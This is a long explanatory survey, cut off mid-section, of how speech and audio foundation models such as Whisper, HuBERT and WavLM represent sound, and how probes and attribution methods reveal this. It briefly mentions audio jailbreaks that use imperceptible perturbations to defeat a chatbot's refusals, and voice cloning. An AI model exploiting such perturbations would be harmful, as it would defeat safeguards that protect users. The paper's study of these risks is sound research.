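# Interpretability and safety research on speech and audio foundation models

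## How speech models turn sound into text and voices

Speech foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on thousands or millions of hours of recorded sound and then reuse for many tasks, including transcription, speaker identification, spoken conversation and speech synthesis. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee et al., 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which developers train one general model, then either feed its output to a smaller model built for a single task or retrain the whole network on labelled examples of that task. Interpretability researchers try to establish what these models compute between the input sound and the output words or voice. Safety researchers study the models' failures and misuse, including transcripts with sentences nobody spoke, spoken requests that defeat a chatbot's refusals, and copies of real people's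 voices.

Speech models are already in wide commercial use. On December 3, 2026, Microsoft released a public preview of a recogniser that covers 65 languages and transcribes an hour of audio in under six seconds. The announcement, *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, recommends it for call centres, meetings, captioning and specialist fields such as healthcare and law. SpaceXAI's Grok Voice handles tens of thousands of customer-support calls a day and runs the assistant in Tesla vehicles, according to the company's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026).

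### From air pressure to frames

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, a 30-second recording contains 480,000 numbers. Each number means little by itself, because even one vowel is a pattern that repeats over hundreds of measurements. Many models therefore start by converting the list into a mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing.

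Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, cuts all audio into 30-second segments (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). It measures 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and repeats, which gives 3,000 columns of 80 numbers per segment. Two convolution layers, which combine each column with its neighbours, then halve the count to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. Whisper's encoder is a transformer, the network design behind text language models, in which every position can draw on every other. It turns each position, or frame, into a vector, which has 1,280 numbers in the largest version.

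A person who speaks 150 words a minute says about 75 words in 30 seconds. That is roughly 100 text tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. Whisper's encoder produces 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of audio, or about fifteen for each token of the transcript.

### Encoders that learn without transcripts

Self-supervised speech models are useful because recordings are plentiful and transcripts are scarce. They train on audio alone, by predicting parts that the training procedure hides. Text models have long trained this way, picking each hidden word from a vocabulary. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) list three reasons why this method does not transfer directly to speech. Each recording contains many sounds, there is no list of sound units to pick from, and nothing marks where one unit stops and the next begins.

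Facebook's *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) learns through a contrastive task, which means it learns by telling the right answer apart from wrong ones. Seven convolution layers take the raw waveform, with no mel spectrogram, and produce a vector about every 20 milliseconds. Training hides about 49% of these vectors, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden vector, the transformer must identify the true content among 101 candidates, 100 of which are distractors from other hidden moments in the same recording. The distractors share a speaker, microphone and room with the right answer, so those properties should help little, and the network has to rely mostly on what the person was saying at that instant.

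The candidates are rounded versions of the vectors. To round a vector, the network replaces it with two entries, one from each of two learned lists, or codebooks. Each codebook has 320 entries, which allows at most 102,400 distinct units. An extra term in the training objective rewards even use of the entries. After pre-training on 53,000 hours of audio without transcripts, Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings). With a separate language model helping to choose the words, it got 4.8% of words wrong on the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a benchmark of read audiobooks, and 8.2% on the harder test set.

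HuBERT builds its vocabulary before training the network. Hsu and colleagues first used k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar vectors, to sort frames into 100 clusters by simple spectral measurements. They then trained a network to predict the cluster number of each hidden frame from the audio around it. The clusters are crude, and a network scored on visible frames would only learn to imitate them. Scoring only the hidden frames forces the network to represent the surrounding sounds well and to learn which sounds tend to follow which. Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent labels matter more for this than correct ones. They then clustered the outputs of the trained network's sixth layer into 500 groups and trained again on those better labels.

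Neither model produces text on its own, so both teams added an output layer for speech recognition that assigns each frame a letter or a blank. The training rule, connectionist temporal classification, merges repeated letters and drops the blanks.

In 2026 these encoders mostly serve as parts of other systems and as research subjects. The Qwen team at Alibaba uses WavLM, a later model in the same family, to teach a speech generator which sounds carry content (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues analyze HuBERT and Whisper in *AudioSAE* (2026).

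### Whisper and the word error rate

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours cover 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours pair speech in other languages with English translations. The team filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those written all in capitals or without commas, but did not check every transcript by hand.

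Whisper pairs its encoder with a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time, based on the encoder's vectors and the text so far. Special tokens at the start set the language, the task (transcribe or translate) and whether to add timestamps, and another marks a segment with no speech. Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". Because it has learned which words usually follow which, it can continue a sentence in ways the audio does not support. During development, for example, Whisper wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many web transcripts include such names. The team fixed this with brief extra training on transcripts without them. Hallucinated text, meaning fluent words that match nothing in the recording, remains a problem in speech recognition.

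The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the meeting starts at nine" and the transcript has "the meeting starts at night", the rate is 20%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. It is undefined for a silent recording, where the divisor is zero, so studies of text that recognisers produce over silence need other measures.

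A changed spelling also raises the error rate as much as a changed meaning. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring cut the error rate on several datasets by up to half, usually because of quirks such as a space inside contractions. Microsoft reports an average error rate of 4.5% for MAI-Transcribe-2.5 on FLEURS, a multilingual benchmark, lower than for ElevenLabs Scribe v3, Gemini-3.5-Transcribe, GPT-Transcribe and Whisper v3 Large. The average leaves out Serbian because some models write it in Cyrillic and others in Latin letters.

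A low error rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of accuracy on other recordings. The best error rate on clean LibriSpeech fell from 5.3% in 2015 to 1.4% in 2021, compared with 5.8% for people. But models trained on LibriSpeech that matched or beat a human there still made about twice as many errors as the human on other datasets.

### Audio language models

An audio language model is a text language model with an audio encoder attached. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the design into an encoder, a projector and the text model. The projector is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the text model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens.

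*Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) describes a model built from Qwen3.5-4B, a text model with about four billion parameters. The researchers kept its architecture and trained weights, and added a projector of about 18 million parameters (0.45% of the text model's size) and a few marker tokens to show where the audio belongs in the prompt. The projector outputs vectors of 2,560 numbers, the size the text model requires as input. The text model then processes these vectors with the same layers it uses for words, although they correspond to no entry in its vocabulary.

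Qwen2-Audio has the same general form. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), which studies it alongside Whisper, describes it as Whisper's large encoder, kept frozen, followed by a text model with seven billion parameters. The text model therefore can't use any information that Whisper's encoder discards.

Newer encoders produce far fewer vectors per second than Whisper's. The encoder in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) produces 12.5 a second, and its successor in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces 6.25, or one every 160 milliseconds. At the latter rate, ten hours of audio become 225,000 vectors instead of the 1.8 million they would at Whisper's rate, so they fit within Qwen3.5-Omni's limit of 256,000 tokens. The Qwen team trained the Qwen3.5-Omni encoder on 40 million hours of audio with transcripts generated by another speech recogniser,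 Qwen3-ASR. OpenAI had tried to keep machine transcripts out of Whisper's training data because the model might learn to imitate their style, and the same risk presumably applies here.

Some audio language models take discrete audio tokens instead of continuous vectors. According to Luo and colleagues, discrete tokens may lose acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors preserve tone and emotion but give an attacker more to manipulate.

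Alibaba offers Qwen3.5-Omni to developers through its cloud service. Other 2026 models in the survey include Audio Flamingo Next, MOSS-Audio and BayLing-Duplex. BayLing-Duplex can listen and speak at the same time.

### Speech generators and codec tokens

Generating a waveform directly is hard because a model would have to choose among 65,536 possible values for every 16-bit sample, more than ten thousand times a second. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out this problem and introduces VALL-E, which instead uses a neural codec, a network designed to compress audio for transmission. The codec cuts sound into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight whole numbers, each of which picks one of the 1,024 entries in its own codebook. The first entry approximates the frame, and each later entry corrects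 the error that remains. Ten seconds of speech become a 750-by-8 grid of these numbers, called codec tokens, and the codec's decoder turns the grid back into sound.

A language model can generate speech in this form much as it generates text. VALL-E receives the sentence to speak, as a string of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), and the codec tokens of a three-second recording. One network continues the first row of tokens frame by frame. Another fills in the remaining seven rows, one row at a time, for all frames at once. This design inherently clones the speaker's voice because the output continues the recording.

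Recent codecs separate words from sound more deliberately. The codec behind the fastest Qwen3-TTS models uses 12.5 frames a second and 16 tokens per frame. WavLM guides the first token towards content, and the other fifteen hold acoustic detail, including prosody (the pitch, timing and loudness of speech). The *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026) describes a codec with 25 frames a second and eight tokens per frame, ordered roughly from linguistic to acoustic. Its developers wanted tokens that a model could predict from text, whereas codecs trained only to reproduce sound put fine spectral detail into the early tokens.

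Storing more acoustic detail in such codes leaves less room for information about the words. The Qwen team also built a codec with a single token per frame, and trained it first to recognize speech and then to reproduce sound as well. The second step raised its word error rate from 7.51% to 10.40% on English recordings from Common Voice, a public collection.

The Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS under an open licence, so anyone can run it. The smaller version can begin speaking within 97 milliseconds. Qwen3.5-Omni has its own generator, the Talker, which turns the text model's output into codec tokens. Microsoft suggests pairing its recogniser with its MAI-Voice generators to build voice agents.

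Thirty seconds of speech take very different sizes across these systems:

| Form | Rate per second | Size for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform at 16,000 samples a second | 16,000 | 480,000 numbers |
| Whisper's mel spectrogram | 100 columns | 3,000 columns of 80 numbers |
| Whisper's encoder | 50 vectors | 1,500 vectors |
| Qwen3-Omni's encoder | 12.5 vectors | 375 vectors |
| Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder | 6.25 vectors | about 188 vectors |
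| VALL-E's codec | 75 frames of 8 tokens | 18,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-TTS's 12.5-frame codec | 12.5 frames of 16 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
| Written transcript | about 3 tokens | about 100 tokens |

### How sound differs from text as an input

Researchers developed most interpretability and safety methods on text models, whose input is a short sequence of symbols from a known list. The Qwen3.5 tokenizer, for example, has 250,000 entries. Sound has no such list, and Mohamed and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a speech vocabulary." Two recordings of the same speaker saying "yes" never contain the same numbers, whereas the written word is the same token every time. An attacker can also change a recording too slightly for a listener to notice, which some audio jailbreaks exploit.

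Neighbouring frames are nearly alike. In Whisper's spectrogram, each 25-millisecond window overlaps the next by 15 milliseconds, and a vowel may stay steady across several windows. wav2vec 2.0 therefore has good reason to hide long stretches of audio, because a network could fill in a single missing frame by copying the one beside it. Methods that delete one position and look for a change have a similar problem, because the neighbouring frames still contain most of the deleted frame's information.

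Speech also has no marked word boundaries, and fluent speakers run words together without a pause. A 400-millisecond word covers twenty Whisper frames. A researcher can look up the activation at a given word in a text model, meaning the vector at one layer and one position, but in a speech encoder must first work out which frames belong to the word. Slower encoders reduce the duplication but make word boundaries even harder to locate, since one 160-millisecond vector can hold the end of one word and the start of the next.

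Finally, every frame mixes the words with the speaker's identity, mood, surroundings and microphone. Speech recognition works best on vectors that leave out who is talking, but speaker recognition needs that information and works best without the words. A general encoder has to support both tasks, so its vectors carry information that a given output may never depend on.

### Tools for examining the models

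A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to test whether they carry certain information. Glazer and colleagues used probes to recover a speaker's gender and accent from Whisper's encoder, although Whisper was not trained to identify either. They first averaged the activations over the whole recording, which avoids having to locate where words begin and end but loses information about when something happened.

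The logit lens passes an activation from a middle layer through the model's own output matrix to show which word scores highest at that layer. It needs a matrix that maps vectors to words, so it works on Whisper's decoder but has no direct equivalent in the encoder.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded while the model processed a different input. If the output changes, the replaced activation contributed to the original output. Glazer and colleagues used white noise as the other input. They also ran a related test, ablation, in which they set the activation to zero.

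A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers use one because, as Aparin and colleagues explain, a model seems to store more features than its vectors have dimensions, so single dimensions respond to several unrelated things. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour.

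Probes and the logit lens show what information an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. The same is true of sparse autoencoders when researchers only read off the features. For example, a probe may recover an accent perfectly from an encoder even if removing the accent information would leave the transcripts unchanged. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by patching, ablation or steering, and find that the output changes.

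Interventions on sound can also mislead. Patching a single frame may leave the transcript unchanged only because the neighboring frames hold the same information. Replacing a whole stretch with activations from white noise removes information about the speaker and the room along with the word, so if the transcript changes, researchers can't tell which loss caused it.

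## What probes find in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper

### The linear probe and its controls

Much of what researchers know about the contents of speech encoders comes from linear probes. A linear probe computes a score for every possible label from a single activation:

$$\mathbf{s} = W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

The activation $\mathbf{h}$ is a list of $d$ numbers. $W$ holds $d$ weights for each of the $k$ labels, $\mathbf{b}$ adds a constant to each label's score, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. Training on labelled examples adjusts only $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Glazer and colleagues apply this formula to Whisper large-v3, whose encoder vectors have 1,280 numbers, so a probe for four accents has 5,124 adjustable values.

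A probe of that size can fit meaningless labels. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can usually reproduce a random two-way labelling of fewer than about $2d$ points, which for Whisper's vectors is about 2,560. A probe could therefore correctly sort all of 2,000 recordings labelled by coin toss. So its accuracy is informative only on new recordings, and even a high score there needs a baseline for comparison.

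The simplest baseline for a probe's accuracy is the share of the most common label, since a probe can reach that score by always predicting that label. Shuffling the labels gives a stricter baseline. For a property of speakers, such as accent, the researcher assigns each speaker a random accent and retrains the probe. If the probe still does well on new clips from the same speakers, it is identifying them by voice, and its original accuracy may have come from that too.

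An untrained network is a useful control because random weights still pass on much of the input. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify which of 40 speakers was talking from a single frame. In a HuBERT with random weights, accuracy rose with depth, and the later layers of the trained wav2vec 2.0 did worse than the random network. They guess that deeper layers, even untrained ones, average over more of the recording. A successful speaker probe on a trained model is therefore weak evidence that training contributed to its success.

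Finally, the speakers used to test a probe should not appear in its training data. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, tested whether probes could tell if a frame's pitch was high or low for its speaker. A probe that recognised the speaker could memorise that speaker's dividing line between high and low pitch, so they kept 6 of their 20 speakers for testing only. The precaution matters less for phonemes. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues got similar results from their phoneme probes with and without shared speakers.

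### From sound to words, and partly back

*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021), an early study of wav2vec 2.0's layers, relied largely on canonical correlation analysis rather than trained classifiers, whose results depend on many design choices. The method compares two descriptions of the same moments of audio, such as a layer's activations and a mel spectrogram. It finds a weighted sum of the features in each so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A weighted average of the correlations gives a similarity score of at most 1.

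In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours, the last convolution layers and the first transformer layers had similarity scores above 0.75 with mel features, although the network receives only the raw waveform. Phonetic information was strongest at layers 11, 18 and 19, and word identity was strongest between layers 12 and 18. To look for meaning, Pasad and colleagues compared the activations with GloVe word vectors, which are learned from text and place words used in similar contexts close together. That similarity peaked in layers 14 to 16.

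After these middle layers, the activations became more like the network's input again. The training task explains this fairly well, because wav2vec 2.0 is trained to pick out the true content of a hidden moment of audio from distractors, so its last layers need to describe sound. When developers fine-tuned the model to transcribe speech, the final layers no longer reverted toward the input, and they encoded word identity better.

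A curve can fall even when the information is still present, because all of these measurements use only the frames that line up with one phoneme or word, and a transformer can move information to other frames. Pasad and colleagues mention this possibility themselves.

### Why HuBERT differs from wav2vec 2.0

In HuBERT, phoneme and word information stays high through the last layers. During training, HuBERT predicts a cluster number, whereas wav2vec 2.0 picks the correct target from among distractors. Unlike wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT also trains in rounds, with each new network learning from labels the previous one produced.

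Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the effects of these two factors by comparing an ordinary HuBERT with one that used wav2vec 2.0's contrastive objective. They trained both for two rounds of 250,000 updates each. The objective made little difference. In both versions, word information in the first-round network peaked at layers 6 and 7 and then fell, as in wav2vec 2.0. In the second round, the peak moved to layer 9 and rose from about 0.60 to 0.66 on the correlation score, and word information fell much less in later layers. Speaker information in the final layers also decreased.

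To test whether more training alone could explain the change, Huo and Dunbar also trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, the total of both rounds. It still resembled a first-round model. A third round of HuBERT training raised the word scores again and lowered the speaker scores further.

One proposed explanation is that clusters from a middle layer already leave out some of what the first network didn't need, so the next network starts from more abstract targets. Speaker information is also at a disadvantage because the spectral measurements behind the first set of labels already play it down, and because each training recording contains only one voice, so the network never compares voices. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment tested only the effect of the training rounds, not its cause.

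Tanibata and colleagues tracked how probe results change during training. They trained both models from scratch on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and saved copies from the 100th update to the 650,000th. HuBERT's update count includes both of its training rounds, and the second round starts from fresh random weights. They probed every layer of each copy with a small neural network instead of the linear formula. The scores below are the best layer's F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and run from 0 to 1.

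| Property | After 100 updates | HuBERT at the end | wav2vec 2.0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch relative to the speaker's own range | about 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Boundaries between phonemes | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Which syllable carries the stress | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Phoneme identity (38 classes) | about 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Infants pick up prosody before they sort out the individual sounds of their language, but Tanibata and colleagues found that the models follow a different order. Phoneme boundaries were present almost from the start, while stress, a feature of prosody, took longer. A property's distance from the raw acoustics predicted when it emerged. Absolute pitch was available early and stayed in the lowest layers, a phoneme boundary is often an abrupt change in the spectrum, and phoneme identity needs context. However, the tasks have different chance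 levels, so the larger gain for phonemes partly reflects more room to improve.

The comparison between HuBERT's two training rounds is firmer. The rounds differed only in their labels. After 250,000 updates in each, phoneme identity peaked at layer 5 in the first and layer 9 in the second, and a purely linear probe found peaks at the same layers. This agrees with the result from Huo and Dunbar's hybrid.

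### Arithmetic with speech sounds

Layer studies show where a network stores information about phonemes but reveal little about its form. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether speech models build each sound out of reusable parts. The consonants [b], [d], [p] and [t], for example, share such parts. The vocal folds vibrate during [b] and [d] but not during [p] and [t]. The lips close for [b] and [p], and the tongue touches the ridge behind the teeth for [d] and [t].

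Suppose that a sound's vector $\mathbf{r}$ is a sum of a part common to all four consonants ($\mathbf{c}$), a part for the place (lips $\mathbf{l}$ or ridge $\mathbf{a}$) and, for [b] and [d], a voicing part $\mathbf{v}$. Subtracting [t] from [d] leaves only the voicing:

$$\mathbf{r}_{d} - \mathbf{r}_{t} = (\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{v}) - (\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{a}) = \mathbf{v}$$

Adding that to [p] should give [b]:

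$$\mathbf{r}_{p} + \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{l} + \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{r}_{b}$$

If the network stored each sound as an unrelated point, the sum would have no reason to land near [b].

Choi and colleagues made 236 such sets of four from TIMIT, a collection of English sentences with hand-marked sound boundaries. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A set passed if the computed [b] was closer to real examples of [b] than a random other sound was, though not as close as two real examples of [b] are to each other. In the last layer, 94% of sets passed for HuBERT and 92% for WavLM. In the best middle layer of wav2vec 2.0, 61% passed. No sets passed with mel spectrograms, and 19% passed with another standard spectral description.

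The networks were trained only on English, so the next test used recordings in 95 other languages. About two thirds of those sets included a sound that English lacks. WavLM still passed 93%, but HuBERT fell to 45% and wav2vec 2.0 to 39%. Structure that holds across languages may therefore be more characteristic of WavLM than of this kind of model in general.

The pass mark is also lenient. A computed [b] could pass and still lie closer to [d] than to [b], because its similarity to [b] only has to exceed the average for other sounds.

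In a second, more persuasive experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform, to turn WavLM's last-layer vectors back into speech. They computed a voicing direction as the average vector of voiced consonants minus the average of unvoiced ones, and added it in varying amounts to the frames of a single consonant. Adding more of it to [b] made voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, start earlier in the synthesized speech, eventually before the point where the lips would open, and subtracting it made voicing start later. Adding a lip-rounding direction to the vowel [i] lowered its resonances as real rounding would, although English has no such rounded vowel. The acoustic measurements moved in the expected direction for all eight features they tried.

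These vectors thus encode degrees of voicing. But the vocoder is a separate network, so the result does not show that WavLM uses the voicing direction in its own predictions.

### Separate directions for speakers and neighbouring sounds

A general encoder has to hold the words and the voice in one vector. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues measured how far it keeps them apart. They averaged the frames of each of 39 phonemes to get 39 points, and those of each of 40 speakers to get 40 more. For each set they found the directions along which the points spread out most. Then they deleted the speaker directions one at a time. If $Y$ holds the phoneme points as rows and $\mathbf{v}$ is a speaker direction of length 1, the deletion is

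$$Y' = Y - (Y\mathbf{v})\mathbf{v}^{\top}$$

The phoneme points collapse towards each other if the two kinds of information share directions, but keep their spread if the directions are at right angles.

They kept most of it in all six trained models. The trained models scored higher than an untrained HuBERT, but the untrained model's last layers also scored fairly high, so the architecture may account for some of the separation. Within each transformer model, phoneme probes performed better on layers with better separation, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.78. Probe performance correlated more strongly with how evenly the phoneme points spread over the available dimensions, at 0.94 across all models and layers.

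Models seem to keep neighbouring sounds apart in the same way. In "obtain", a voiced [b] comes just before an unvoiced [t]. If a frame in the [t] added up the features of both sounds, its vector would contain voicing but nothing to show which sound was voiced. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for "this sound is voiced", "the previous sound is voiced" and "the next sound is voiced", using only the middle frame of each sound. In WavLM's last layer, directions for different positions were nearly at right angles to each other. The pattern extended to two sounds before and after, with shorter vectors for more distant sounds.

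The division also follows the boundaries between sounds rather than fixed time intervals. As an unvoiced sound gives way to a voiced one, evidence that the next sound is voiced falls and evidence that the current sound is voiced rises. On average, the two curves cross at the frame where TIMIT's annotators marked the boundary. WavLM's vectors therefore contain something close to these boundaries, even though they aren't marked in the audio. A single frame also describes several sounds at once, which complicates any claim about which sound it represents.

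### Do words remain after the phonemes are gone?

Word probes are similarly hard to interpret, because a successful one may only be detecting phonemes. The sounds in "cat", for example, are enough to identify the word. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) tried to remove the phoneme information before probing for words.

They took a LibriSpeech development set, which is separate from the training data, and labelled every frame with its phoneme and its word, one of 8,217. They rescaled each dimension of the activations to an average of zero and the same spread. Next, they fitted a regression that predicts a frame's activation from its phoneme label alone. With a single label as input, the prediction is roughly the average activation for that phoneme, $\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}_{p}$. Subtracting it leaves a residual:

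$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}_{p}$$

They then trained new linear probes on the residuals, one for phonemes, to check the removal, and one for words.

At HuBERT's layer 9, the phoneme probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 28%. Always guessing the most common phoneme would give 11.6%, so some phoneme information remained. Part of it remained because Huo and Dunbar left one-phoneme words, such as "a", out of the regression to avoid subtracting whole words by accident. When they included those words, phoneme accuracy dropped below 16% in layers 1 to 10.

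Subtracting the phonemes hardly reduced word accuracy. Before the subtraction, accuracy peaked at a little over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0, and that pattern remained afterward.

Neighbouring sounds could explain this result, since a frame also contains information about the phonemes on either side. Huo and Dunbar therefore repeated the subtraction with pairs of phonemes and then with triples (the current phoneme and one on each side). Removing triples lowered accuracy considerably for words of three to six phonemes, but the probe in those best layers stayed well above the 50.3% achieved by always choosing the most common word for a given triple.

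Because the subtraction uses the true label, it shifts each phoneme's frames by a different amount and can add label information to them. In HuBERT's last convolution layer, phoneme accuracy rose from 46% to 78% after the subtraction, which was meant to remove phoneme information. The check on layer 9 rules out most of this problem in that layer, at least for linear probes.

It is harder to tell what the surviving word information consists of. WavLM's frames carry traces of sounds two positions away. If HuBERT's do too, a frame in the middle of a five-phoneme word could describe the whole word even after the middle three phonemes are gone. Huo and Dunbar accept that the models may encode long stretches of sound without representing the word itself, but their experiment does show that the word probe draws on more than three phonemes at a time.

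*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad et al., 2024) compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". In every layer of every model tested, the representations of similar-sounding words were closer together than those of synonyms. Synonyms were still closer than random pairs, so the models do encode some word meaning.

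They also questioned a popular type of test of understanding, in which a model classifies spoken commands such as "turn on the lights". A simple classifier given only a count of the words in each command, and nothing about their meaning, scored 100% on the standard version of one such test. Speech models had scored over 99% on it, which people could easily have mistaken for comprehension.

The two findings are compatible because a network can make it easy to tell "dog" from "dig" without placing "dog" near "puppy". The methods also differ. Choi and colleagues mostly fed the models single words cut from their sentences, and cosine similarity weighs all dimensions together, so meaning confined to a few dimensions could be obscured by the others. Huo and Dunbar make this fair objection, but it doesn't establish how much meaning the models encode.

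### Gender, accent and meaning in Whisper

Glazer and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings to identify speaker gender from the activations of Whisper's encoder. On 500 test recordings, accuracy was 55.5% at layer 0 and 94.6% at layer 25. Speakers in LibriSpeech's test sets do not appear in its other subsets, so this result probably does not depend on voices heard in training. Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, was right 87.8% of the time when they asked it for the speaker's gender.

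The accent result is much less secure. A probe at layer 22 distinguished New Zealand, Welsh, South African and Indian English with 97.0% accuracy on 337 test clips, but the paper's appendix reports 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Neighbouring transformer layers rarely differ that much, and chance variation on 337 clips is about two points. The appendix percentages are consistent with a test set of 50 clips per accent, so the two sets of figures may come from different test data. The lower figures are still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

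Either set of results could be inflated if the same speakers appear in both the training and test clips. Glazer and colleagues do not mention keeping speakers separate in this experiment. Their clips come from a public collection, westbrook's *English_Accent_DataSet*, which has about 50,400 training clips and 1,620 test clips, but dividing the clips does not by itself keep each speaker in only one set. Accent collections often contain few speakers. AccentDB, a different collection, has 13 speakers for its four native accents, according to TensorFlow's catalogue. With about three speakers per accent, a probe could learn to recognize the voices instead of the accents.

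Recording conditions are another possible shortcut. If all the Welsh clips came from one microphone or one broadcaster, a probe could identify the channel instead of the accent. Whisper's encoder does contain information about recording conditions, since another of the probes separated LibriSpeech's "clean" recordings from its harder ones with 90.0% accuracy. A better accent test would hold out whole speakers and recording sources. It could also run the probe on the pauses between words, where a high score would suggest that it was detecting the room or microphone.

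To test for meaning, Glazer and colleagues synthesised spoken words from categories such as fruits, tools and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. Average accuracy in the last encoder layer was 85.6%, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that the encoder "understands semantics", but the experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because they report no control for how the words sound. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", for example, and many professions end in "-er". Countries were indeed the easiest category, at 91.2% on average. But academic subjects also share endings, such as "-ology" and "-ics", and averaged only 73.0%, so endings can't fully explain the results.

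Two controls from the work on HuBERT would help here. One is to subtract the phonemes before probing, as Huo and Dunbar did. The other is to give a simple classifier only the list of phonemes in each word and measure how close it comes to 85.6%.

### Privacy

Storing or transmitting encoder vectors instead of recordings doesn't fully protect speakers' privacy, because a probe can recover gender from the vectors. The probe needed one average vector per recording and 2,000 labelled examples, which almost anyone with the vectors could manage. Recovering accent would be more sensitive, if that result holds for new speakers, because accent can suggest a person's origin. Neither gender nor accent identifies an individual by itself. These findings don't cover transcripts, because the probes used the encoder's vectors and not the text produced from them.

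Since speaker and phoneme directions are separate, one could try to remove speaker information by deleting the speaker directions and keeping the rest. Huo and Dunbar point out that someone has to decide how many directions to delete, and that the usual ranking, by how much the speakers' averages vary along each direction, doesn't measure how much speaker information each one carries. A direction with little variation may still identify a speaker. Taking vectors from the last layers of a later-round HuBERT also reduces speaker information, but the experiments show that some remains.

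Even if a linear probe cannot recover a speaker's accent or identity from the cleaned vectors, an attacker can train a larger, nonlinear classifier that might. Before calling the vectors anonymous, a developer would have to train such classifiers on them. Tests for traits such as accent should use speakers who are absent from the training data, and tests for identity should use new recordings of speakers who are in it.

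## Which parts of a recording an output depends on

Input attribution directly tests which parts of a recording an output depends on. Researchers score each part by how much the output changes when that part changes, and plot the scores over the spectrogram as a saliency map. A probe can recover a speaker's gender from Whisper's encoder, but unlike attribution, it does not test whether any word of the transcript depends on gender.

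Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the probability of an output word is to a tiny change in each input number. They need only one or a few backward passes through the network, but the scores can be unstable. *Listening with Attention* (2026) reports that maps of these scores for speech recognisers are often too diffuse to interpret word by word. Perturbation methods hide parts of the recording, run the model again and compare the outputs. They are slow, but they work on any model and measure the effect of an actual change to the recording.

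### Masking a spectrogram in patches

*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) presents a perturbation method for models that generate text one token at a time. The method first divides the mel spectrogram into patches, using a clustering algorithm from image processing. The algorithm groups neighbouring points of similar energy, so a patch tends to follow a real feature of the sound, such as a formant (a resonance of the vocal tract). The method repeats this with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio, up to a limit for long recordings.

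It then runs the model 20,000 times, each time hiding a random half or so of the patches. After run $i$, it measures how far the model's probabilities for the token have moved, over the whole vocabulary:

$$r_i = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P_i(v)}$$

$P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ given the full recording, and $P_i(v)$ is its probability given the masked one, with the same preceding text in both cases. If the mask changes nothing, $r_i$ is zero. The score for time $t$ and frequency $f$ is the average of $r_i$ over the runs that hid that point:

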